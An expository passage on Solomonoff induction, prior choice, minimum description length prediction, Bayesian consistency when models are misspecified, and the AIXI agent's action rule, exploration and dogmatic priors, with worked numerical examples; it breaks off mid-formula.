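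A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that a nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. R is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the weight w(μ)/R(x) converges to a value above zero. Dominance keeps R at or above w(μ), so the weight never exceeds one.

We can check this with the two coins, using the Bayes mixture in place of M. If the 3/4 coin is in use, R is 6/9, or 2/3, after 1, 1, 0. Another 1 would lower it to 15/27, and a 0 would raise it to 1. The expected value of R after the next flip is 3/4 · 15/27 + 1/4 · 1, which is also 2/3.

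A related result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the weight of the true hypothesis μ ever falls far. R starts at no more than 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100, which would mean that μ had dropped to a hundredth of its prior weight, is at most one in a hundred.

### Posterior odds that never move

For any two hypotheses ν and ρ, Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds as

w(ν | x) / w(ρ | x) = ( w(ν) / w(ρ) ) · ( ν(x) / ρ(x) ).

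If two hypotheses ν and ρ are observationally equivalent, the ratio ν(x)/ρ(x) is 1 for every possible sequence x, so the odds between them stay at their prior value whatever is observed. Such hypotheses can still differ about what exists, and in that case observations can't show which ontology is right.

Suppose the data are the readings of a single thermometer. One program simulates the weather of the whole planet, finds the thermometer and prints its readings. Another uses the same laws of physics but calculates only what it needs for the readings, so it skips any storm that can't affect the thermometer. The two programs print the same readings, but if the second were an accurate account of the world, the skipped storms would not exist. Suppose the instructions about what to skip make the second program 40 bits longer. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, the odds are 2^40 to 1, or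 about a trillion to one, in favour of the program that simulates the whole planet. Even a million years of readings would not change these odds, because both programs predict the same readings.

The planet program has to specify where the thermometer is. Similarly, any program that simulates a world to predict what one observer sees has to describe both the universe and the observer's place in it, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* says Solomonoff inductors treat the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a mechanism that produces the observer's experiences. Only bits of sensory data and of action cross the barrier between the observer and the mechanism, so Bayes' rule compares programs only by what they send across it.

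A hypothesis, as defined here, is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, so the two weather programs express the same hypothesis. Whether the programs appear separately in the posterior depends on how the forecaster assigns prior weights.

### Two priors for the same predictor

Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the usual Kolmogorov-based prior with an "a priori prior", which comes directly from the definition of M as the output of a universal machine with random input. Each working input begins with a description of some hypothesis, and the prior weight of a hypothesis is the probability that a random input begins with one of its descriptions. The Kolmogorov-based prior instead gives a weight of 2^(−K(i)) to entry i in a numbered list of hypotheses, in which the same hypothesis can appear many times.

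| | A priori prior | Kolmogorov-based prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs for the same hypothesis | Their weights add up to one weight | Each has its own entry and weight |
| Weighted average of the hypotheses | Exactly M | M up to a constant factor |
| Can a program approximate the weights from below? | Probably not | Yes |
| Effect on the weights of changing the machine | No fixed limit | At most a constant factor |

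Lang's prior would combine the two weather programs into one hypothesis, so the posterior would contain nothing about skipped storms. The Kolmogorov-based list would keep the two programs separate, with fixed odds between them.

A hypothesis can have a large weight under the a priori prior without having a short program. If it has no program shorter than 120 bits but about a million of that length, its weight is roughly that of a hypothesis with a single 100-bit program. Lang suggests that physics may have many equivalent programs, for instance because the choice of coordinates is free. For single strings, having many long programs guarantees that a short one exists. The proof collects all the programs that print a given string. Doing the same for hypotheses would require deciding whether two programs give the same probability to every sequence, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang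 therefore thinks that the guarantee probably fails for hypotheses.

The a priori prior is also sensitive to the machine. If a universal machine requires every description of a hypothesis to appear twice in a row, a hypothesis with one 100-bit description falls from a weight of 2^(−100) to 2^(−200), and one with a 1,000-bit description falls from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−2000). The reduction grows with the length of the description, so no constant factor bounds it for all hypotheses.

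The Kolmogorov-based prior also has weights at least as high, up to a constant factor, as those of any other prior that a program can approximate from below. Among such priors, it therefore gives the best error bound, up to an added constant. Lang concludes that it is probably the better basis for further theory, but he finds it arbitrary because almost any other weights of this kind would also average to M up to a constant factor. He considers his own prior more natural.

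In the comments, a reader asked in what sense the two priors differ if they give the same distribution over sequences. Lang replied with the example behind Ann and Ben's priors, which uses two hypotheses and their even mixture. The reader answered that the important choice was M and that everything after it looked like a choice of notation.

Lang then claimed that the difference could matter in practice, because a forecaster who puts all the weight on the even mixture can't update, while one who divides it between the two components can. The reader asked whether he meant that the even mixture itself doesn't learn from the data. Lang agreed that he had overstated the difference and withdrew the claim. The even mixture's weight stays at 1, but its predictions shift towards whichever component fits the data, exactly as the other forecaster's do.

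Lang still saw a difference in meaning. On one account, a random event in the world decides which component will run. On the other, one component was running all along and the forecaster doesn't know which. Another commenter noted that the difference has no practical effect for anyone who uses only the predictive distribution, although some variants of AIXI use the posterior weights directly.

Cole Wyeth, who discussed the post with Lang, suggested using a Friedberg numbering to reconcile the two priors. A Friedberg numbering is a program-generated list that contains every object of some class exactly once. Such lists exist for the partial computable functions (those that a program can compute, though it may run forever on some inputs). If one existed for M's hypotheses, someone could use it to build a universal machine in which each hypothesis had only one description. With a further step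 that compresses the positions in the list, the a priori prior would match the Kolmogorov-based prior up to a constant factor.

Wyeth calls the existence of the list an unverified guess, which Hutter once suggested to him but probably doesn't believe. Even if it exists, only one of the two weather programs could be on it, and which one would depend on how someone had constructed the list, not on any fact about storms. M and all the other mixtures would also still be on it, so the weights would still not be unique.

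### Weights and machines

Solomonoff defined M by random inputs to a universal machine, but it can also be defined as a weighted average. Researchers already knew that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that they produce exactly the same class of predictors, leaving aside the probability of the empty sequence.

In one direction, the weight of each description is the total probability of the machine's inputs that start with it. In the other, given any positive weights that a program can approximate from below and that add up to at most one, one can construct a universal machine that reserves, for each entry on the list, a share of the random inputs equal to its weight. Someone who wants particular prior odds between two programs can therefore choose a machine that has them.

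The "non-equivalence" in the paper's title concerns a larger class, the semimeasures on M's list that dominate every hypothesis on it. Some of these aren't universal mixtures. To construct one, take M, change the probability of each first symbol to 1/2, and halve the probabilities of all longer sequences. The result is at least half of M everywhere, so it still dominates every hypothesis. But it isn't a universal mixture, because its probabilities for a first 0 and a first 1 add up to one. A universal mixture gives positive weight to every hypothesis, including some that may stop before printing anything, so its probabilities for the first symbol add up to less than one.

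This predictor has Solomonoff's guarantee without coming from a prior over all the hypotheses. The exception is small because its predictions are identical to M's from the third symbol on. Wood and colleagues leave open whether universal mixtures have any advantage for induction beyond dominance.

### Notation for forecasts, or beliefs about what exists

The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction can be understood either as a way of writing down a forecast (the predictive reading) or as claims about what exists, which makes the posterior a belief about what exists (the realist reading).

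The predictive reading fits the mathematics well. Solomonoff's 1964 paper defined the predictive probability, M(xy)/M(x), and people who divide M into hypotheses in different ways all get the same predictions, so on this reading Ann and Ben don't disagree about anything. The reading also has a long tradition in statistics, which *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* traces to de Finetti, Leonard Savage and others. The paper describes statisticians who judge models and priors by what they imply for prediction, or even derive the model from the predictive rule. Someone could begin with the forecasts for the two-coin problem, notice that they are exchangeable, and obtain the coins from de Finetti's theorem.

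A drawback of the predictive reading is that it leaves out beliefs about things that will never affect the data. Most people think that storms happen in places without thermometers, and would think so even if no trace of those storms could ever reach them. Someone deciding whether to send supplies to an island from which no news will ever come has a reason to care whether storms strike it, even though the forecasts of thermometer readings are the same either way.

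A realist can point out that scientists already prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. The skipping program is the planet program with an added exception, and the prior penalises the exception. In a discussion of Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, the commenter gjm defends a modest version of this view. In gjm's version, if two explanations of the same observations are given as precise programs, we should regard the shorter one as "more likely right", all else being equal. The comparison has to use the shortest version of each program, so that clever coding doesn't count in a theory's favour. Since no algorithm can find the shortest version in general, the comparison is always provisional. gjm treats the principle as a promising heuristic that has worked well so far, and says that nobody has a conclusive reason to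 think simpler programs are more likely to be right.

The main difficulty for the realist is the choice of machine. Some programming languages skip unused calculations by default. On a universal machine that works this way, the skipping program is the simpler one, and the planet program needs extra instructions to calculate storms that nobody will see. This could reverse the odds of a trillion to one. Data eventually correct the machine's effect on the predictions, but not its effect on the odds between the two weather programs, because no observation bears on those odds. A realist therefore needs a reason independent of the data to think that one machine's measure of simplicity is a guide to what exists.

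Lang's post starts by assuming that a random program generates our world. He regards the universal distribution as a useful model rather than as literally true, partly because its dependence on a particular machine seems unnatural to him.

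## Choosing one hypothesis, and models that leave out the truth

A Bayes mixture predicts with every hypothesis that still has weight. A forecaster could instead pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and predict as if it were true. This usually takes less computation. In a realizable problem, the predictions still converge to the true probabilities, but the guaranteed upper bound on their total error is exponentially larger than the mixture's.

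### Predicting with the best hypothesis

The usual name for this method is minimum description length, or MDL. It selects the hypothesis ν that minimises

−log₂ w(ν) − log₂ ν(x).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the data x given the hypothesis. Their sum is the negative logarithm of w(ν) · ν(x), so the selected hypothesis has the highest posterior weight.

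After 1, 1, 0 in the two-coin example, MDL selects the 3/4 coin and assigns probability 0.75 to another 1, while the mixture assigns 0.625. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives a similar example with two coins whose probabilities of heads are 1/3 and 2/3. If the 1/3 coin has a posterior weight of 2/3, the best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is 4/9.

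Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study two ways to predict with MDL. Static MDL selects one hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. They point out that much of machine learning approximates this, since people often fit one model, such as a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and predict with it alone. Dynamic MDL selects a hypothesis separately for each possible continuation. If ρ(x) is the largest value of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν, dynamic MDL assigns the value ρ(x*a*)/ρ(x) to the next symbol *a*. These values can add to more than one. Before the first toss of the two coins, they are 0.75 for a 1 and 0.75 for a 0, so the forecaster has to rescale them to 1/2 each.

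If the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 2^(−K), the limits on the total expected squared error are as follows.

| Predictor | Limit | Limit for K = 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,048,590 |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8,388,608 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22,020,096 |

Each extra bit of complexity adds 0.69 to the mixture's limit and roughly doubles the others.

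The term 1/w is the price of rescaling. The mixture never needs it, because its probabilities for the continuations of x add up to at most ξ(x). With ρ the sum can be larger than ρ(x), and rescaling then adds at most (Σ_a ρ(xa) − ρ(x)) / ρ(x) to the log loss. The expected cost weights this by μ(x), and μ(x)/ρ(x) is at most 1/w. The total cost is therefore at most 1/w times the sum of all the differences Σ_a ρ(xa) − ρ(x). In that sum, the terms for sequences of one length cancel against those for the next, and what remains is at most one. (This is the argument for hypotheses whose probabilities add up exactly. Semimeasures need a small correction, which leaves the limit unchanged.)

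The factors 8 and 21 come from a triangle inequality, since the square root of the total squared error behaves like a distance. In units of √(1/w), dynamic MDL without rescaling is at most √8 from the truth, and static MDL is at most √3 from dynamic MDL. Static MDL is therefore at most √8 + √3 from the truth. Squaring this sum gives about 20.8, which Poland and Hutter round up to 21. A better proof might lower these factors, but no proof can remove the dependence on 1/w.

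In one example, there are N hypotheses with equal weights. The true one is "1 forever". Each of the others is a run of 1s followed by 0s forever, with one hypothesis for each run length from 0 to N − 2. At each of the first N − 1 steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. Dynamic MDL compares the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best that predicts a 1. These have equal weight, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. With N = 2^20, this continues for about a million steps, and the total squared error is about 524,000. The mixture sums the weights of all the surviving hypotheses that predict each symbol, so at the first step it gives a 0 a probability of about one in a million. Its total squared error over all time is about 1.29.

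MDL's total error can also be this large when every hypothesis is a coin. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, consider a fair coin and 2^K − 1 others whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All the coins have equal weight, and the fair coin generates the data. If a coin's chance of heads differs from 1/2 by d, it takes roughly 1/d² tosses to rule that coin out. Until then static MDL may select it, which adds an error of about d² per toss. Each coin therefore contributes about the same amount to the total, however small d is. The total is at least (2^K − 5)/84, or about 12,500 for K = 20, counting only the error on one symbol.

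Errors of this kind do little harm in practice. With coins, the expected error after n tosses is at most of order K/n, so most of the total error comes from tiny errors spread over a very large number of tosses. But in the example with runs of 1s, the forecasts are useless for a million steps. Poland and Hutter also show that the total error for coins stays proportional to K if hypotheses of similar weight aren't clustered around the true one. One such case is when the possible chances are finite binary fractions and each binary digit takes at least one bit to encode.

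### The shortest program as a predictor

An extreme form of MDL uses only the shortest program that reproduces the data. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. In *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, Hutter (2003) studies the predictor m(xa)/m(x), where m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)). M sums the contributions of all such programs, while m keeps only the largest one.

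The values of m and M are extremely close, but their predictions need not be. Hutter proves that m's predictions converge if the source is computable and deterministic. He could show fast convergence only for the symbols that actually appear, and the rate for the other symbols is unclear. If the source involves chance, the predictions can fail to converge with nonzero probability.

One obstacle is that program lengths are whole numbers, so m(xa)/m(x) can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If a coin shows 1 with probability 3/4, this ratio can never approach 3/4. Rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 gives the more probable symbol 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, which also leaves out 3/4. M can approach 3/4 because it adds up many programs of different lengths.

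Vitányi and Li are more favourable to predicting with short programs. They show that, for a continuation y of fixed length on a random sequence, the added length Km(xy) − Km(x) equals minus the logarithm of y's true probability, up to an additive constant. The most compressible continuation is therefore close to the most probable one. This is compatible with Hutter's negative result, because a one-bit error in the length changes the corresponding probability by a factor of two. They recommend making y long enough that the constant matters little.

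Compression can be used for prediction without choosing a hypothesis. Vitányi and Li separately treat its use for identification, which requires choosing one. Suppose 19 of 20 data points lie exactly on a parabola. MDL selects the parabola because a description of it and the one exception is shorter than a description of a straight line with 18 exceptions or of a degree-19 polynomial that passes through every point.

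The selected hypothesis can still be false. If a fair coin happens to show only 0s, MDL selects "always 0", while Bayes' rule with a suitable prior selects the fair coin. Vitányi and Li write that for their idealised version of MDL "there are only data and no true hypothesis".

### When the posterior finds the truth

Doob proved the basic positive theorem about identification in 1949. It implies that if every hypothesis on a list has positive prior weight, and the infinite sequence would settle which one is true, then the posterior converges to the true hypothesis with probability one. The sequence would settle this for two coins with different chances of 1, because the long-run frequency of 1s tells them apart, but not for the silver and copper coins.

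The proof treats the posterior weight of a hypothesis as a running estimate of whether that hypothesis is the source. As data accumulate, the estimate converges to the probability that someone who had seen the whole sequence would assign. If the whole sequence determines whether the hypothesis is the source, the estimate converges to 0 or 1. Poland and Hutter report a related theorem, which Andrew Barron proved in 1985, that MDL also selects the true hypothesis from some point on if the hypotheses are distinguishable in this way.

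Otherwise, MDL can select a false hypothesis forever, as their own example shows. The true source always emits 0 and has a prior weight of 1/8. The only other hypothesis assigns probability 2^(−t) to a 1 at step t, independently of the past. It gives an endless run of 0s a probability of about 0.29, so the data never refute it. Its posterior weight falls from 0.875 to about 0.67 and stays there, so MDL always selects it. By step 20, its forecasts are within one in a million of the truth.

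In another of their examples, the posterior weights of the true hypothesis and a false one both approach 1/2, and with probability at least 3/4, which of the two has slightly more weight keeps changing forever. A forecaster trying to identify the best hypothesis would never settle on one, even though the predictions of both MDL and the mixture converge.

Doob's theorem also covers independent observations from a continuous range of hypotheses, such as coins with every chance between 0 and 1. If the hypotheses give different distributions, the conclusion holds for all of them except a set with prior weight zero. In a problem with infinitely many unknown parameters, that set can contain most of the distributions a statistician would care about.

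*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives an example in which someone repeatedly measures an unknown quantity θ. The errors are independent and symmetric around zero, but their distribution is unknown. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, made symmetric, that starts from a guess at the shape of the errors and gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of every symmetric distribution. A neighbourhood here contains distributions with nearly the same averages for smooth bounded quantities. For some error distributions, the posterior for θ keeps moving back and forth between two wrong values and never settles on the true one.

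This happens, for example, when the guess at the shape is a Cauchy curve, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. A Dirichlet process generates only discrete distributions, in which exact repetitions are common. If the real errors never repeat exactly, the evidence about θ is nearly the same as if the model assumed Cauchy errors. Suppose θ is 0 and the errors are spread smoothly over two short intervals around 2 and −2. The Cauchy likelihood then has peaks near 1.73 and −1.73, and the odds of either peak over the true value grow by a factor of about 1.25 with each measurement. Neither peak has a lasting advantage, so which one is higher depends on random runs in the data.

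The predictive distribution fails here too. Because the model requires symmetry around θ, it assigns the mirror images of past measurements about the same probability as the measurements themselves. When the posterior for θ is concentrated near 1.73, the mirror image of −2 is about 5.46, so the forecaster gives values around 5.46 a probability of about 1/4, although they never occur.

*Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?* (Barron, 1987) gives a stronger condition on the prior that guarantees good predictions. For every ε above zero, the prior must give a positive total weight W(ε) to hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth is at most ε per observation. The Dirichlet process fails this condition because the relative entropy from a smooth distribution to a discrete one is infinite.

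The argument extends dominance from one hypothesis to a group. If the hypotheses within ε of the truth have total weight W(ε), the mixture's probability for any data is at least W(ε) times the average probability under those hypotheses. Over n observations, its expected extra log loss is therefore at most ln(1/W(ε)) + nε, or an average of ln(1/W(ε))/n + ε per observation. For example, if W(0.001) is one in a million, the average over 100,000 observations is at most 0.00114. Because ε can be as small as we like, the average goes to zero as n grows. No single hypothesis needs positive weight, and the proof doesn't use the posterior.

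Under the same condition, the posterior can stay on hypotheses that are far from the truth. The following is a simplified version of an example that Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman give in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (1999). The data are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A "comb" is a hypothesis that divides this interval into a million equal cells and assigns twice the uniform density to a particular half of them and zero to the rest.

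After 20 observations in different cells, only about one comb in a million is still possible. But each surviving comb gave every observation twice the uniform density, which multiplies its weight by 2^20, or about a million. The two effects cancel, so the combs as a group keep nearly the same odds against the uniform distribution. Each comb is badly wrong because it rules out half of the interval, but the average of the surviving combs is almost exactly right, with a density of 2 in the 20 cells that already contain data and 0.99998 everywhere else.

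More data would eventually refute all the combs with a million cells. The prior in the full example includes ever finer combs, so the data never refute all of them, and it gives very little weight to hypotheses close to the uniform distribution. The posterior then stays on the combs, while the average predictive error goes to zero. (If the uniform distribution itself had positive weight, Doob's theorem would apply and the posterior would concentrate on it.) Barron and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates near the truth under an additional condition. For each sample size n, the prior weight outside some set of limited complexity must shrink exponentially with n. The weight of the finer combs shrinks too slowly to meet this condition.

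### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

In all of these cases, the prior gives weight to the truth or to hypotheses near it. Suppose instead that the coin is fair and the forecaster considers only the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin, with equal prior weights. If d is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s so far, the posterior odds in favour of the 3/4 coin are 3^d to 1. Each 1 adds 1.58 bits to the logarithm of these odds, and each 0 subtracts 1.58 bits. Since 1s and 0s are equally likely, the log odds follow a random walk. With probability one, they return to zero infinitely often and pass every bound in both directions.

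The predictive swings with them.

| Ones minus zeros (d) | Odds for the 3/4 coin | Predictive for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 81 | 0.256 |
| −2 | 1 to 9 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.744 |

A random walk spends most of its time far from zero. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that d is between −2 and 2 is only about 2.4 per cent. Otherwise, the forecaster is nearly certain of one coin and puts the probability of a 1 within 0.01 of 1/4 or 3/4. The forecast was exactly right before the first toss. If the coin's real chance were 0.6, the log odds would drift towards the 3/4 coin, and the forecast would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.6.

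The mixture still has a guarantee relative to its hypotheses. Each coin has a prior weight of 1/2, so by dominance the mixture's total log loss is at most one bit more than the better coin's on every sequence, whatever produced it. With more hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss is at most K bits more than that of any hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−K).

The mixture is guaranteed to predict well only if one of its hypotheses does. Someone who knew the coin was fair would lose exactly 1 bit per toss, or 10,000 bits over 10,000 tosses. Each of the two hypotheses loses 2 bits when its less likely side comes up and 0.415 bits otherwise. That averages 1.21 bits per toss, 0.21 more than the true model, so each is expected to lose about 12,075 bits over the same tosses. The hypothesis that turns out better typically loses about 60 bits less than that, and the mixture loses at most one bit more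 than that hypothesis.

*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010) separates several tasks by what the forecaster assumes about the source. Besides the realizable case, it considers a non-realizable case in which the source may not be on the list, but some hypothesis on the list predicts it well. In the "fully agnostic" case, the forecaster assumes nothing about the source and tries to predict at least as well as the best hypothesis on the list. The fair coin belongs to the fully agnostic case because neither biased coin predicts it well.

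How much harder prediction gets under weaker assumptions depends on how error is measured. Ryabko proves that if forecasts of the whole future must merge with the truth in total variation, a predictor that solves one of the tasks for a given list solves every task for that list. Under average relative entropy of next-symbol forecasts, each weaker assumption makes the task strictly harder. For example, some predictor learns every stationary source, meaning one whose probabilities don't change over time, but no predictor does as well as every stationary hypothesis on every possible source. A predictor can do this for the smaller set of hypotheses in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones.

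### Good predictions from poor hypotheses

With the two coins, the mixture ends up predicting no better than its hypotheses. In other cases, a mixture can predict better than all of its hypotheses while the posterior favours some of the worst. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They generated data from a simple regression problem in which about half the points lay exactly on the true curve at a single place and the rest were noisy. Their models could represent the true curve but assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. As the data grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more terms, which were further from the truth than a simple model that was also among the hypotheses.

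The complicated curves agreed where the data had no noise and disagreed elsewhere. Their average prediction was therefore narrow there and wide elsewhere, like the real data. No single model could have this shape, so the average had a lower log loss than any of them. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression", because the average compresses the data better than the best single model does.

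A coin example shows why Bayes' rule then gives more weight to poor hypotheses. The coin is fair, but half the prior weight is on the hypothesis that it lands 1 with probability 0.6. The other half is spread evenly over patterns, which are fixed lists that give a 1 a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4 at each toss. The 0.6 hypothesis has an average loss of 1.03 bits per toss, and any single pattern has an average loss of 1.21 bits. But whatever has happened so far, half of the patterns give the next 1 a probability of 1/4 and the other half give it 3/4. Their average forecast is therefore always 1/2, which has a loss of only 1 bit per toss.

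Bayes' rule compares the 0.6 coin with the patterns as a group, and the group's weight depends on how well its average prediction does. After 1,000 tosses, the odds have moved towards the patterns by about 29 bits on average, a factor of some 700 million. Almost all of the posterior is then on patterns that are much worse than the 0.6 coin at predicting the next toss. Bayes' rule has favoured the patterns that happened to match the past, so a pattern drawn from the posterior typically lost about 0.81 bits per toss on the old data, less than the true hypothesis did, but it will lose 1.21 on new data.

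The two biased coins' forecasts did not average out in this way, because only one of the coins had much weight at most times. With the patterns, there are always many that predict heads on the next toss and many that predict tails.

In this example the predictive distribution is exactly right, so it is the best basis for any decision about the next toss. In the regression problem it was better than the models but still wrong, and its low log loss did not guarantee low error by other measures. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the curves the posterior favoured had a much larger squared error than the best curve available.

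They propose to raise each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior respond more slowly. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict, rather than how well their average does. In the coin example, a power of 1/2 reverses the result, and the odds move by about 35 bits towards the 0.6 coin over 1,000 tosses. The predicted probability of a 1 becomes 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, so predictions get slightly worse, but the posterior favours the best single hypothesis on the list.

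## How AIXI chooses actions from predictions alone

In the examples so far, the forecaster's choices had no effect on the data. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home still learns whether it rained. AIXI is an agent for problems in which actions affect both what happens next and what the agent observes. It still chooses actions using only its predictive distribution, but accurate predictions no longer guarantee good choices.

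### The agent and its rule

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At step t, the agent performs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history h consists of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible.

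A hypothesis ν is now an environment. It gives a probability ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) to the percepts on the left of the double bar, supposing that the agent takes the actions on the right. It gives no probabilities to the actions themselves, and a percept can't depend on actions that come after it. The Bayes mixture is

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

For AIXI, the sum runs over all environments that a program can approximate from below, with prior weights such as 2^(−K(ν)). This ξ is the counterpart of M for an agent. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, AIXI's action at step t is

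a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m),

where argmax means the action that makes the expression largest. It is easiest to read from the right. At the last step, each action has an average reward over the percepts that might follow, and the agent would take the best one. That gives a value to every possible situation one step earlier, and the calculation works back in this way to the present.

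Suppose an old lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A new lever always gives 1 under one hypothesis, with weight 0.1, and always gives 0 under another, with weight 0.9. The agent has n steps left and can switch levers at any time. If it stays with the old lever, it gets 0.5n in total. If it tries the new lever first, it gets n with probability 0.1. Otherwise it gets nothing on the first step, switches back and gets 0.5(n − 1). The expected total from trying the new lever is therefore 0.55n − 0.45, which is more than 0.5n when n is above 9. So AIXI tries the new lever if it has at least ten steps left, although the expected reward of that one pull is only 0.1. An agent that acted only on the most probable hypothesis would never try it.

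AIXI has no separate procedure for learning or exploring. The mixture assigns probability 0.1 to a reward of 1 from the first pull of the new lever and, if that reward occurs, probability 1 to the same reward from a second pull. AIXI's later action can depend on the result of the first pull because the formula takes the maximum over later actions inside the sum over earlier outcomes.

Besides ξ, the rule needs a lifetime or some other way to limit how much future rewards count. In one of Hutter's examples, s days of work in a row entitle the agent to s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent that lives forever always does better by working a little longer, so it never takes the holiday, even if it knows the true environment. Most later work avoids this by discounting, which gives future rewards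 weights that have a finite sum.

### Values are averages over the posterior

The value V_ν^π(h) is the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is a sum over possible futures, each with its reward multiplied by its probability. The mixture's probability for a future is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. Changing the order of the two sums gives

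V_ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V_ν^π(h),

which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves as the linearity of value.

As with a single forecast, we can calculate the left-hand side from ξ without the posterior weights, so AIXI can choose actions without judging which environment is real. If two people divide ξ into hypotheses differently, as Ann and Ben did with the coins, their agents agree on the value of every policy and can differ only in how they break ties.

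### Actions taken and actions never tried

Solomonoff's theorem carries over to the percepts that follow the agent's own actions. In the proof, Hutter remarks, the actions are "pure spectators". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar result for values. If the true environment μ has positive prior weight, then for any policy π that the agent follows,

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

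with probability one as the history grows. The mixture dominates μ, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem its forecasts of the whole future under π merge with the truth. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values can differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities behind them.

This is called on-policy convergence because it concerns the policy the agent follows. Off-policy predictions, about actions the agent could take but doesn't, need not converge. Suppose the new lever is replaced with a door that locks behind anyone who goes through it. Under one hypothesis, with weight 0.9, the reward behind the door is 0 forever. Under the other, which has weight 0.1 and is true, the reward is 1 forever.

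| | Value if the room pays 0 (weight 0.9) | Value if the room pays 1 (weight 0.1, true) | AIXI's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever forever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go through the door | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

AIXI pulls the lever. Both hypotheses gave probability 1 to the reward of 0.5 that follows, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.9 and 0.1. The calculation is therefore the same at every step, and AIXI never opens the door. Its predictions about the lever are all correct, so its total prediction error is zero. Yet it loses 0.5 at every step compared with an agent that knows which hypothesis is true, whereas in the umbrella problem zero error would have meant zero extra loss.

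AIXI's choice is correct given its weights. If many agents faced such doors and nine rooms in ten gave no reward, the agents that went through would average 0.1. AIXI lacks information that it can't get safely. If a reliable source told it which hypothesis was true before it chose, its expected reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55, so identifying the true hypothesis would be worth 0.05. A window in the door would provide the same information, and AIXI would look through it if looking reduced its reward by less than 0.05.

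Hutter uses a more extreme case to show that no agent could avoid this kind of failure in every environment. An agent's first action leads to either heaven or hell, and a second environment swaps which action leads to which. Whatever the agent does first, it loses everything in one of the two environments. Hutter also shows that an agent can learn far more slowly than a forecaster even when no action is irreversible. In his example, only one of 2^20 buttons gives a reward. If an agent tries them in a fixed order, the right button could be the last, after more than a million failures. A forecaster makes at most 20 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence whose shortest program has 20 bits. The agent can take so much longer because each failure rules out only one button, while a forecaster sees the right symbol after each wrong guess.

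Hutter notes that AIXI's actions approach the best ones only if its predictions also converge for the actions it doesn't take. Some kinds of environment remove this requirement or ensure that it is met. One is sequence prediction, where the data don't depend on the guesses. Another is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the last observation contains everything relevant and the agent can always return to any earlier state. A Bayesian agent restricted to that class approaches the best possible value if it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

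### A prior that enforces any policy

The example assumed the weight of 0.9 on an empty room, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can make every alternative to a given way of behaving look just as unpromising. They call this a dogmatic prior.

Take any computable policy π and any small ε above zero. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π. After the first action that π wouldn't take, ν gives reward 0 forever. Now form a new mixture,

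ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

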